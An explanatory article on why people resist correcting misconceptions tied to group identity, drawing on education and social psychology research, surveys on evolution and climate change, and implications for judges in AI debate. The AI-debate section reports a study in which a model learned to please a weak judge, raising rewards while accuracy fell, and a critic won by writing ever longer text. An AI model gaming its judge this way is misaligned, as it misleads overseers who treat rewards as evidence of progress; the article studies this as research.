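# Motivated resistance to correcting misconceptions that are tied to group identity

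## Misconceptions, group identity and the judge in AI debate

Motivated resistance to correction is the tendency to keep a false belief because giving it up would mean losing something, such as standing in a group, a moral commitment or trust in familiar authorities. Much of the research concerns evolution and climate change. The subject is also relevant to training AI systems, because one proposed method relies on a judge, often a person, to decide which of two arguments is right.

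Only some stubborn beliefs are tied to group identity. For example, one learner, Daniel, thinks that heavier objects fall faster than light ones, while another, Ruth, rejects human evolution because her parents, her pastor and most of her friends do.

Daniel's mistake is common. Vicovaro (2014), in *Intuitive physics of free fall*, asked 50 psychology students to imagine dropping cardboard boxes of equal size, weighing 20, 120 or 220 grams, from heights of up to 2.25 metres, and to rate their speed just before landing. Weight makes practically no difference from such heights. Of the 25 students who only looked at the boxes, three gave ratings that depended on height alone, as physics requires, while 20 in effect multiplied weight by height. Weight affected the ratings slightly more among the other 25, who held each box as they imagined its fall. This fits Vicovaro's explanation that people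 feel a heavy object push harder on the palm and carry that push over into the fall. Air resistance gives heavier objects a small lead over long drops, but a later review, Vicovaro (2023), *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, reports that weight affected which falls looked natural to viewers even in animations that allowed for air resistance. The 2014 article also cites a study in which 52% of a sample of fourth-year university physics students reasoned as Daniel does. A belief can evidently outlast years of teaching even when nobody's loyalties depend on it, so persistence alone is poor evidence that people are motivated to keep a belief.

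Ruth's case looks different. Bloom and Weisberg (2007), in *Why Do Some People Resist Science?*, trace resistance to science to intuitions that form in early childhood and to trust in the people who make a claim. Few of us can check what geologists say about the age of the Earth, so we judge whether to trust the geologists instead. Ruth does the same with her pastor. Many people who accept evolution have likewise taken scientists' word for it. Bloom and Weisberg point out that most adults who say they believe in natural selection describe it wrongly, as a process in which animals somehow give birth to better-adapted young.

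Ruth's case is partly like Daniel's. Small children see purpose everywhere (four-year-olds explain that lions exist "to go in the zoo"), which makes evolution hard to grasp in any community. But intuition can't be the whole explanation, because Americans are more likely to reject evolution than Germans or Britons, and childhood intuitions are presumably much alike in the three countries. Americans don't differ in the same way on astronomy. About one adult in five thinks the Sun goes round the Earth in all three countries.

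Suppose both learners read a refutation, a message that identifies a misconception as wrong and explains the correct account. Daniel's might suggest dropping a large stone and a small one from shoulder height. He has to give up a guess about stones, and nobody he knows will mind. Ruth may understand every sentence of hers and still reject it, because she distrusts the people who wrote it or because agreeing would set her against her family. A clearer explanation helps with anything she has not understood, but does little about her distrust or the conflict with her family.

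### Terms and distinctions

A misconception is a belief that conflicts with well-established knowledge and shapes how a person interprets new information. Some education researchers dislike the word because they think it suggests that students' ideas are mere defects. *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, an essay defending the term, finds that researchers now use it interchangeably with rivals such as "alternative conception". Researchers disagree more substantively about what a misconception is made of. For example, many students think that cheetahs became fast because they needed to be. One view is that this answer comes from a stable private theory, which the student will apply to other animals as well. The other view, developed by the education researcher Andrea diSessa, is that the student assembles the answer on the spot from a loose intuition that need causes change, and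 may answer the next question quite differently. There is evidence for both. A refutation presumably works best on stable misconceptions, since it has to name a belief that the reader recognises as her own.

Conceptual change means revising an existing belief or concept rather than adding a new fact. Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by a wish to reach a particular conclusion as well as a wish to be accurate. It is called identity-protective cognition when the goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of a valued group. Identity here means a person's sense of belonging to that group. A conclusion is congenial if it fits the group's position and uncongenial if it conflicts with it.

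Epistemic trust is willingness to accept a claim because its source seems competent, honest and well-meaning. It is easily confused with loyalty. Bloom and Weisberg describe a study in which people gave their opinion of a welfare policy after learning which party supposedly backed it. The party label mattered most, although the participants sincerely believed they had judged the policy on its merits. They may have wanted to side with their party, or they may have treated its endorsement as information, much as people trust a doctor's advice on a drug. The result fits both explanations, which call for different remedies.

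A person can understand a claim, accept it, say that she accepts it or act on it, and any of these can happen without the others. Ruth might write a faultless exam answer on natural selection and believe none of it. Bloom and Weisberg describe people who accept natural selection without understanding it. Someone may tell a pollster something she doesn't believe to signal loyalty to a group, which researchers call expressive responding. A farmer may call climate change a hoax and still buy seed that suits hotter summers. Exams mostly measure understanding and polls measure what people say, but acceptance itself is harder to measure.

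### Four conditions, and what they leave out

The classic account of how people give up a concept comes from science education. Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, took it largely from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, who had described how scientists abandon one theory for another. Often a learner can deal with something new by means of concepts she already has, which Posner and colleagues call assimilation. Sometimes she has to replace or reorganise the concepts themselves. This is accommodation, and it usually requires four conditions:

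- Dissatisfaction: she has met problems that her present concept does not solve, and has lost faith that it will.
- Intelligibility: she can make enough sense of the new concept to explore what it implies.
- Plausibility: the new concept looks able to solve the old problems, and it fits with other things she knows.
- Fruitfulness: it promises to open up new areas of inquiry.

Dissatisfaction with an existing belief is the hardest condition to meet. Posner and colleagues interviewed students and instructors about special relativity, the theory in which time and length depend on the observer's motion. One student, shown why two clocks must disagree, insisted that time "only goes at one rate". She reconciled the result with this belief by likening it to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets the zero. A tutor treated the shortening of a moving rod as an effect of perception.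 People can also doubt the theory behind an observation, dismiss a finding as irrelevant, or keep science separate from the "real" world. An anomaly troubles only people who understand why it is an anomaly, feel that they have to reconcile it with their other beliefs, care about consistency, and have seen their attempts to explain it away fail. The interviews illustrate this account but do not test it, and Posner and colleagues had not yet examined whether teaching based on it works.

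Ruth could find evolution perfectly intelligible and still treat it as just what her biology teacher wants to hear. Her community affects whether she finds it plausible, because the new idea has to fit with her other beliefs, including the belief that the people who raised her are reliable. The four conditions don't include what Ruth might lose by agreeing. Posner and colleagues built their model around ideas and evidence, though they did not think motives unimportant and called deep conceptual change "strenuous and potentially threatening".

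Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993) objected to this in *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*. They called a model "cold" if it dealt only with cognition and treated the student as a small scientist. Scientists belong to a community that expects them to look for understanding and coherence, but many classrooms have no such norm, and students arrive wanting good grades, friends or the admiration of their peers. Such a student may never attend to a discrepancy closely enough to become dissatisfied, so motives can determine whether the four conditions operate at all. Pintrich and colleagues proposed adding students' goals, the value they place on a task, their confidence that they can do it and their sense of control over the outcome. They also wanted to include features of the classroom, such as the kinds of task, how authority is distributed and how work is graded. Strike and Posner had by then largely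 conceded the point, writing in 1992 that the theory had to include motives and their social sources.

This was more an argument than a finding. Pintrich and colleagues acknowledged that there was virtually no research on motivation and conceptual change, and much of the evidence they drew on was correlational, such as the finding that students who want to master a subject report deeper study strategies. Most of the motives they discuss also concern schoolwork, such as a student's confidence in physics, rather than the wish to keep one's place in a church. Their framework could include a case like Ruth's, but they say little about such cases. Later models of motivation and emotion try to fill this gap.

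### The judge in AI debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks that people cannot assess unaided. The debaters state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge's verdict serves as a training reward, so each system learns to argue in ways that win. They hoped that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, if one debater recommends a holiday in Bali but the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the other has an incentive to point this out. The judge then only has to check the point about the passport, which she might never have thought of herself. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer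 that may be wrong and nobody argues back.

Debate setups differ in how they determine which answers the models defend. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, which can be the same. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment that made models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the lone consultant does not have to defend a falsehood, which makes it easier to attribute any advantage of debate to the presence of a critic.

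A little notation shows how much rests on the judge. Let H stand for the judge's decision, with 1 for a win by the first debater, Alice, and 0 for a win by her opponent, Bob. If each makes one statement, Alice can win on question q when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement x that prevails whatever reply y Bob gives. More rounds add more alternating terms. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof lets the designer choose a suitable H. Now suppose that the judge sides with a congenial answer no matter what Bob replies. H is then 1 for every y, Alice wins with a false answer, and Bob's skill is of no use. Irving and colleagues saw the danger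 and asked whether any argument would move a judge who already believes Alice's false opening. They expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, and left open whether people reach it.

If Ruth judges a single debate about human origins and picks the side she finds congenial, she gives one wrong verdict, which someone else can overrule. But when her verdicts train a system, the debaters learn from them. If appeals to her community's authorities win, later debates will contain more of them. Human time is also expensive, and Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it handle most debates. Ruth's attachment would then help decide debates that she never reads. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but an attachment biases verdicts in the same direction each time, and judges from Ruth's own community will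 probably share it. Their errors would be correlated, meaning that several judges would make the same mistakes, so adding more such judges would not remove them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that would extend a strong judge's reasoning and magnify a weak judge's biases.

Both effects appeared when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to please the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. A critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In preliminary runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote increasingly long texts and won almost every time, because the judge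 favoured length. Training reinforces whatever reliably wins, and that mechanism carries over to group identity, even though a preference for long text is not loyalty to a group and nobody's standing depends on a mathematics problem. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling because they had the answers, but on a contested question without an answer key, rising rewards would look like progress.

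### What the evidence could establish

No single kind of study can settle how far people like Ruth would distort such training. Surveys can measure how many people reject evolution or human-caused climate change, and whether rejection is more closely associated with religion and party than with knowledge. But they record only what people say and don't show what causes the rejection.

Laboratory experiments give better evidence about causes. Researchers can show all participants the same study and reverse only its conclusion, so that half of them see a conclusion they like. If the two halves then rate the study's quality differently, the conclusion has affected their judgment. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but people with good grounds for a belief also have reason to doubt a study that contradicts it.

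Correction experiments randomly assign people to read a refutation or something else, so they can establish whether the message changed people's answers and, with follow-ups, whether the change lasted. For Ruth, the most informative design keeps the message fixed and varies who delivers it or what people would lose by agreeing. If more people accept the same words from a different speaker, unclear wording cannot have been the only obstacle. Classroom studies have less control but involve real teachers, classmates and grades. They can establish whether understanding and acceptance change together over weeks of ordinary teaching, although classes that weren't randomly assigned may have differed from the start.

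Experiments with AI debate can show whether hearing both sides brings a judge closer to the truth than consultancy does. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that the researchers must know the right answer while the judge does not. This is a problem for questions tied to group identity, because judges tend to feel sure of the answer already. If the debaters do not learn from the verdicts, the experiment measures how judges respond to the arguments those systems make now, which may differ considerably from the ones they would make after thousands of rewards from a judge.

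## Theories of why people resist correction

Suppose Ruth rejects evolution, reads a clear refutation of her view, and doesn't change her mind. She may have skimmed it because the subject bored her. She may have felt threatened and stopped reading carefully, or looked for reasons to dismiss it. She may also have had decent grounds for distrusting whoever wrote it. Psychologists have developed theories based on each of these explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right.

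### Engagement with the message

Lombardi, Sinatra and colleagues (2024) recall that two education researchers, Janice Dole and Gale Sinatra, were struck by the article in which Pintrich and colleagues complained that accounts of conceptual change were too cold. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson saw their early ideas at a conference and suggested that models of persuasion might help them. In *Reconceptualizing change in the cognitive construction of knowledge*, Dole and Sinatra (1998) drew on cognitive psychology, social psychology and science education to build the Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model.

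The model starts with the learner and the message. NCSE's *Cognitive Reconstruction of Knowledge Model*, a diagram adapted from the 1998 article, lists the relevant characteristics of each. (NCSE is the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that supports the teaching of evolution and climate change.) The learner's existing idea may be strong or weak, coherent or patchy, and she may be more or less committed to it. Her motivation can come from dissatisfaction with that idea, the topic's relevance to her life, the people around her or a general enjoyment of thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. The message may be more or less comprehensible, coherent, plausible and rhetorically compelling.

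How deeply a learner engages with a message depends on both the learner and the message. A deeply engaged learner notices where the new account conflicts with her own and tries to resolve the conflict, and she ends up changing her mind strongly or not at all. A learner who barely engages changes her mind weakly or not at all. If the content doesn't engage her, a peripheral cue such as a likeable speaker may still have some effect.

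Ruth could read every line closely without changing her mind. That would be consistent with the model, because her present view is coherent and she is committed to it, so no single reader can refute the model. Across many readers, though, those with more dissatisfaction or need for cognition should change more. Thomas and Kirby (2020), in *Situational interest helps correct misconceptions*, tested this with 360 people at two American universities, who read a refutation of common misconceptions about HIV and AIDS. Readers who found the text itself interesting engaged more, and those who engaged more changed more. But other supposed sources of engagement, including need for cognition, a lasting interest in the subject and the feeling of cognitive conflict, did not significantly predict change. Thomas and Kirby measured interest rather than manipulating it, and probably few of the participants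 had friends who would mind what they concluded about HIV.

Nadelson, Heddy and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Change in Science Teaching and Learning*, fault the model for neglecting culture, emotion and learners' habits. Its diagram includes the people around the learner, but only as one influence on her motivation, and doesn't explain how a church or a family exerts that influence. Nadelson and colleagues also doubt that a new idea usually replaces the old one. A student who thinks of a battery as a tank of electrons can learn the correct chemistry and still return to the tank idea when an old torch grows dim, because an emptying tank would behave the same way. A relapse in the follow-up test of a correction experiment can therefore look like resistance even though the person may have accepted the correction willingly.

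A later model gives plausibility a larger role. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) propose that judgments of plausibility may be pivotal on topics where scientists and laypeople find different things plausible, and they include feelings and motives in their model. This fits Ruth better, since human evolution may seem absurd to her before she has considered any evidence for it.

### Challenge and threat

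Gregoire's 2003 model tries to explain why teachers who like a school reform, and sincerely believe they are carrying it out, often go on teaching much as before. In the model, a teacher hears a message that conflicts with her beliefs about teaching. If she doesn't see that it applies to her, she feels no stress, gives it little thought and changes little. If she does see it, she feels some stress and then appraises the message as a challenge or a threat, depending largely on whether she thinks she has the skill, time and support to cope.

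In the remaining steps, according to Nadelson and colleagues, a teacher who sees the message as a challenge wants to approach it, works through it systematically and may undergo real conceptual change. A teacher who sees it as a threat wants to avoid it, processes it hastily and changes superficially at best.

The model predicts that a comfortable message will fail, because teachers who hear that a reform is more or less what they already do have no reason to think hard about it. *Applying a Cognitive-Affective Model of Conceptual Change to Professional Development* (2010) followed three science teachers in a large school district in the southwestern United States during a long programme on inquiry-based teaching, using their lesson plans, their essays and classroom observations. The teachers changed, including in how they taught, when the message set off a stress appraisal, and rejected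 the message when it did not. Three cases can illustrate this sequence, but they can't show that stress caused the change. A teacher who already takes a message seriously may feel stress for that reason.

Ruth would need different help to cope than a teacher would. Better study skills would not help her much, but knowing someone in her church who accepts evolution and has kept all his friends might. If Gregoire's account carries over, reducing the threat should make Ruth read more carefully, so that strong arguments persuade her more than weak ones. If she merely became more agreeable, and weak arguments for evolution persuaded her as much as strong ones, threat would still matter, but the account would be wrong that it acts by changing how carefully she reads.

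### Wanting a conclusion and needing a reason

Social psychologists had argued about motives and reasoning for longer than education researchers. Many had assumed that people believe flattering things about themselves because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that cognition alone could explain all the supposed evidence. For example, a student who expects to do well has reason to blame a bad mark on the exam. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to get past the stalemate by asking how wishes could affect the process of reasoning.

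Kunda distinguishes two kinds of goal in reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the memories and rules most likely to produce it. They search their memory for support, combine what they find into an argument, and draw the conclusion only if they think the argument would persuade a dispassionate observer. Because they do not notice that the search was one-sided, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

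Ruth might recall Piltdown Man, a fossil forgery that scientists exposed in 1953, and her pastor's talk about gaps in the fossil record, but not the museum visit that impressed her when she was twelve. Everything she recalls could be true, because her wish has affected only which memories come to mind.

It is less clear what happens once Ruth starts examining an unwelcome claim. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe two views in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. On one, people apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome claims. On the other, they apply the same standards but look harder for faults in unwelcome claims and barely examine welcome ones. If Ruth's only problem is that she gives welcome claims too little scrutiny, having her examine both kinds equally closely should remove most of the bias. That would not help if she applies different standards to them.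 Both processes may well operate at once.

People's need to justify their beliefs limits wishful thinking. Kunda expected people to give up a belief they wanted to hold once they could no longer construct a respectable argument for it, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do reach a tipping point when unwelcome evidence becomes overwhelming. AI debate could weaken this limit, because a judge who wants a certain answer no longer has to construct the argument for it. One of the debaters does that for her, probably better than she could. The opposing debater can attack the argument, but the judge need only find it respectable enough to adopt.

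Accuracy goals reduce some biases. In experiments that Kunda reviews, researchers told people that they would have to justify their judgments, or that a judgment would affect somebody's life. These people relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays, and jurors in a simulated murder trial gave less undue weight to what they heard first. The instruction worked when people received it before the evidence but not when they received it afterwards, just before giving their verdict, so careful judgment seems to depend on how people take the evidence in.

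The participants in those studies of accuracy goals mostly had no reason to prefer one conclusion, so the results don't show how such a goal affects someone who also badly wants their view of evolution to be right. Trying to be careful can also make judgments worse. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person paid more attention to irrelevant details, which made their predictions less accurate. However, Hutmacher and colleagues report more recent experiments in which payments for accuracy, or reminders to be accurate, reduced motivated reasoning somewhat.

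### When holding the group's belief pays

Kunda counted any wish about the outcome as a possible motive, including a coffee drinker's wish to keep enjoying coffee. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, focused on the wish to stay in good standing with a group and argued that acting on it can make sense for the individual.

In remarks at an Earth Day event at Yale, published by the Cultural Cognition Project, Dan Kahan argued that what an ordinary person buys, votes for or says in public about the climate is too inconsequential to affect global warming. If she gets the science wrong, the mistake makes neither her nor anyone she cares about less safe. But taking the "wrong" side in her own community can lose her the support of people she depends on, so in his view she should be expected to handle information in whatever way keeps her in agreement with them. In *Bounded rationality*,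 another Cultural Cognition Project piece, Kahan calls this "perfectly rational" and adds that people who are good with numbers and evidence can do it better than others. He and others have tested that prediction in experiments on motivated numeracy.

The argument is easier to test when written as a comparison. Let s be what dissent would cost Ruth socially, and c what she would lose by acting on a false belief in her own life. Let q be the chance that her opinion changes what society does, and D the total harm, to everyone she cares about, if society acts on the false belief. Holding the group's belief pays, even if it is false, when

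s > c + qD.

Kahan's argument depends on c and q being close to zero for climate change. That is often true, but c is not small for a farmer choosing seed or a family buying a house on a low coast, and it can be large for someone deciding whether to vaccinate a child. Hardly anybody outside biology acts on beliefs about human origins, so Kahan's argument ought to apply to Ruth even better than to climate sceptics. If people deny climate change just as readily when a mistake would harm them personally, the individual calculation can't be what sustains their denial.

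The product qD needs more care than it usually gets, because q is tiny but D may be very large. A one-in-ten-million chance of tipping a decision worth $100 to each of 300 million people is worth $3,000 in total. Ruth's own share of that is negligible, but the total may matter to her if she also cares about strangers. Kahan's conclusion is therefore safest for people who care only about their own circle.

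Friends can punish only what they can observe, so Ruth could accept evolution privately and keep quiet about it without social consequences. The risk of punishment gives her a reason to say what her friends expect, but only a weaker reason to believe it, such as the strain of pretending for years. It also doesn't explain how she would come to believe it. She can't adopt a belief just because it benefits her, and would still need something like Kunda's search for a respectable justification.

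People who reject evolution may know what biologists think but decline to say they agree. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan describes a test of this idea with a sample of 2,000 Americans. When asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, about 80% of relatively non-religious people with average science comprehension answered correctly, compared with about 30% of relatively religious people with the same comprehension. The gap disappeared when the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution". The added words would not have helped religious respondents who didn't know the theory. But the new wording also changed the question from what is true to what the theory claims. Someone who knows the theory and sincerely thinks it false would have given the same answers, so the result can't show that these respondents secretly accept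 evolution.

In *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, Kovaka (2019) objects to the idea that denial is mainly a way to show pollsters which side one is on. She argues that if saying one believes in climate change betrays one's side, then presumably believing it does too. She adds that people's votes and their tolerance of inaction suggest that they mean what they say. The first argument holds only for people who would feel disloyal even in private. The evidence from voting is more persuasive, although voting is also a way of supporting one's side.

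On this account, s should be almost zero for an anonymous judge in an AI debate because her friends won't learn her verdict, and c is almost zero because she personally loses little if she picks the wrong debater. With so little at stake, habit may decide her verdict. If she is used to reading in ways that protect her standing, she may do so even when her verdict is anonymous.

### Trust in the source

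Sinatra, Kienhues and Hofer (2014) combined several of these ideas, arguing that the public faces three challenges with science: reasoning about knowledge and how people acquire it, overcoming bias in that reasoning, and overcoming misconceptions. Someone might understand natural selection well and still take a disagreement between two biologists as proof that nobody knows anything. Sinatra and Hofer (2016), in *Public Understanding of Science*, added epistemic trust.

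The synthesis describes several obstacles but does not put them in sequence or rank them, so it is hard to predict which one will stop a given reader from accepting a correction. It does imply that removing one obstacle will often leave the others in place. A lesson that corrects Ruth's misconceptions but ignores her views about evidence should therefore have little effect on what she accepts. If such lessons were regularly enough, the synthesis would be more elaborate than it needs to be.

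A rival theory explains resistance by whom people trust for information, not by what they wish were true. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people who reject established science, like those who accept it, are usually deferring to sources they have reason to think competent and well-meaning. Shared values are a reasonable but fallible sign that a source means well.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far such reasoning can go. Say that Ruth and her classmate Naomi both give human evolution, claim H, a probability of 0.20. A biologist then tells them that H is true. Each thinks there is some probability r that he is reliable, in which case he reports the truth 95% of the time. Otherwise he asserts H 90% of the time whatever the truth, perhaps because his career depends on it. They regard his reliability and the truth of H as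 independent before he speaks. Write A for the event that he asserts H. Then

P(A given H) = 0.95r + 0.90(1 − r)

P(A given not H) = 0.05r + 0.90(1 − r)

P(A) = 0.20 × P(A given H) + 0.80 × P(A given not H)

After the biologist asserts H (event A), the probability of H becomes 0.20 × P(A given H) divided by P(A). A reliable biologist would assert H with probability 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23, so the probability that he is reliable also changes, from r to 0.23r divided by P(A). Naomi starts with r = 0.9 and Ruth with r = 0.2.

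| | Naomi (r = 0.9) | Ruth (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance he asserts H if H is true | 0.945 | 0.910 |
| Chance he asserts H if H is false | 0.135 | 0.730 |
| Overall chance he asserts H | 0.297 | 0.766 |
| Belief in H afterwards | 0.189 / 0.297 = 0.64 | 0.182 / 0.766 = 0.24 |
| Trust in him afterwards | 0.207 / 0.297 = 0.70 | 0.046 / 0.766 = 0.06 |

Naomi and Ruth began with the same opinion of H and heard the same report, and neither wants H to be false, yet their beliefs in H are now 40 percentage points apart. Both trust the biologist less because he said something they thought unlikely, but Naomi still mostly trusts him, while Ruth barely does. If he gives a second report that is independent of the first, given his reliability and the truth of H, Naomi's belief rises to 0.73, while Ruth's rises only from 0.238 to 0.242.

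In this example a correction can't backfire by lowering Ruth's belief in H, because the biologist is always at least as likely to assert H when it is true as when it is false. At worst, it leaves her belief unchanged. A correction could backfire only if Ruth thought he was actively misleading. Suppose she thinks an unreliable biologist asserts H 60% of the time when it is true and 95% of the time when it is false. With r = 0.2, her belief then falls from 0.20 to about 0.18 by the same rule.

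Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, pointed out that two people who follow Bayes' rule can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence if their background assumptions differ. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied this kind of model to climate change. When they told Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus, acceptance of human-caused warming rose among Australian supporters of free markets but fell among the strongest American supporters of unregulated markets. A model in which a small number of Americans actively distrusted climate scientists could reproduce the fall. Distrust would therefore be enough to explain the result, but some other process may have produced it.

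Kovaka describes people who reject human-caused warming even though they see themselves as on the side of science and know that most climate scientists accept it. General distrust of science does not easily explain their view. She suggests that many Americans, whatever their politics, have mistaken ideas of what good science looks like, and that organised climate denial exploits these ideas. One columnist she quotes conceded that most climate scientists probably believe in human-caused warming, but insisted that the science was far from settled. Someone who thinks that real science leaves no dissenters can trust science in general while placing little trust in climate scientists. Kovaka calls her case circumstantial, and party affiliation is still needed to explain why people apply the mistaken standard to climate science and not to, say, astronomy.

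Levy's defence also depends on where r comes from. Ruth may have a low opinion of biologists because of what her pastor told her. His honesty about everything else in her life is some reason to trust him, but not much reason to trust him about fossils. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is reasonable only if the person acquired the old evidence reasonably, and that people choose whom to trust. If Ruth chose her sources years ago partly because she liked what they told her, that preference would still affect her beliefs, even if she followed Bayes' rule exactly at every later step.

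### Telling motive from prior belief

People tend to believe what they want to be true, and they also tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. A message therefore almost always fits both a person's wishes and her prior beliefs, or neither. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem.

Motivated reasoning can lead to the same belief as distrust that was there from the start. Suppose Ruth had trusted the biologist as much as Naomi did until she heard his claim, then persuaded herself that he would have made it anyway and reasoned as though her trust, r, had been 0.2 all along. Her belief in H would still end at 0.24, but this time because she was protecting her beliefs. Conversely, suppose Naomi has a friend who trusts the biologist at 0.9 but starts with a belief in H of 0.80. After they hear him assert H, the friend's trust is 0.89 and Naomi's is 0.70.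 A researcher who asked them only afterwards how credible he was would find that the person who disagreed with him thought him less credible, and could easily mistake this for motivated reasoning.

Measuring beliefs and trust before people see the message rules out some of this. An experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), described by Hutmacher and colleagues, went further by asking participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and others not. The ratings from those who didn't know the results provided a baseline, because the results couldn't have influenced them. Both what participants wanted to be true and what they already believed contributed to biased ratings.

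That is better evidence for a motive than polarisation alone. But a person may think a policy works because she supports it, or support it because she thinks it works, and asking about the two separately doesn't show which is true. Party membership would be an even cruder measure of what people want, because some conservatives strongly favour climate policy, and their party would predict the wrong bias.

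A cleaner test would create the stake instead of measuring it. Researchers would choose a question on which participants have no opinion and tell all of them which answer their group favours, so that everyone has the same information about the group. They would then give participants a source whose past record is visible, with half seeing a good record and the rest a poor one. Independently of the record, they would vary whether participants expect other members of the group to see their answers. Afterwards, everyone would bet privately on which answer is true.

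If people are updating on trust, their bets should depend on the source's record and not on the audience. If they are protecting their identity, an audience should shift even their private bets towards the group's answer when the source's record is held fixed. If the audience changes their public answers but not their bets, the most likely explanation is expressive responding. Another group would need to answer in front of strangers whose views they don't know, because studies in Kunda's review found that just expecting to explain themselves can make people read more carefully.

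Even this design would not recreate a religious upbringing. Participants would have much less at stake during an hour in front of an audience than Ruth has with her family, so a null result might only mean that the stake was too small. For evolution and climate change, researchers mostly have to rely on loyalties that people already have.

Experiments also cannot settle whether Ruth is being irrational. By a Bayesian standard, it can be rational for her to be more sceptical when examining a claim she dislikes, because it conflicts with what she has good reason to think. By a stricter standard, she should judge a study's methods the same way whether or not she likes the result. Hutmacher and colleagues note that the choice between these standards is normative, and that treating evidence unequally could be a problem for society under either. Similarly, if Ruth judges AI debates, rewarding a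 debater for a false answer trains it the same way whether she was protecting her friendships or reasoning soundly from distrust.

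## Surveys of belief in evolution and climate change

If loyalty or distrust keeps Ruth from accepting evolution, religious and political groups should disagree about it even when their members know the same amount of science. Researchers can check this with surveys, although the answers depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

### How many people accept human evolution

The newest figures come from Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026), an online poll of 1,012 American and 1,001 Canadian adults in June 2026. In the United States, 47% thought that humans evolved from less advanced forms of life over millions of years, and 39% thought that God created them in their present form within the last 10,000 years. In Canada the figures were 62% and 20%. Among Americans, 57% of Democrats, 47% of independents and 39% of Republicans accepted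 evolution. Among Canadians, acceptance ranged from 79% of voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party to 53% of Conservative voters. The Canadian parties are at least as far apart as the American ones, but Canadian Conservatives accept evolution almost as often as American Democrats do, so party can't be the whole reason Americans are more sceptical.

Religion divides Americans more sharply. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 36,908 American adults between July 2023 and March 2024 and gave them three options. A third said that humans evolved and God had no role, 47% said that God guided or allowed human evolution, and 17% said that humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time. While 93% of atheists chose evolution without God, 6% of evangelical Protestants did. Including those who said God had a role, 71% of evangelicals accepted evolution and 26% rejected it.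 Rejection was about as common among people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" (16%) as among Catholics (17%), so people can reject evolution without belonging to a church.

Two months after Pew finished its survey, Gallup found that more than twice as large a share of Americans rejected human evolution. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports a May 2024 poll in which 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years, 34% said that humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said that they evolved without it. Both surveys let people combine God with evolution, but only Gallup's creationist option mentioned God. Respondents who wanted to give God some credit therefore had two options in Gallup's poll and one in Pew's. This may explain the gap, although the surveys differed in other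 ways too.

Pew Research Center (2019) randomly assigned respondents to one of two ways of asking about evolution. Some first had to say whether humans had evolved, and could credit God only in a second question. Others chose in a single question between no evolution, evolution with a role for God, and evolution without one. Nearly a third rejected evolution in the two-question version but only 18% in the single question, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans' complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019). The difference was largest among white evangelicals and Black Protestants, who were twice as likely to say that humans had evolved when they could credit God in the same answer, as Christianity Today's *A Poll on Theistic Evolution* reports. The same person might sincerely tell one pollster that evolution never happened and another that God guided it.

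### How many accept human-caused climate change

Americans divide mainly by party on climate change. In a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 48% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, including 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. Another 22% blamed natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming and 17% weren't sure. Since 2016, the share blaming human activity has stayed between 45% and 53%, and the gap between the parties has been at least 46 points.

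Views also vary within each party. The share blaming human activity for warming was 87% among liberal Democrats, 66% among other Democrats, 31% among moderate and liberal Republicans, and 14% among conservative Republicans. About four in ten Republicans under 30 gave that answer, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. A young Republican who accepts human-caused warming may have plenty of friends in the party who agree. The age difference could mean that the party will change as older members die, or that people become more sceptical as they age, but interviews with different people at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations.

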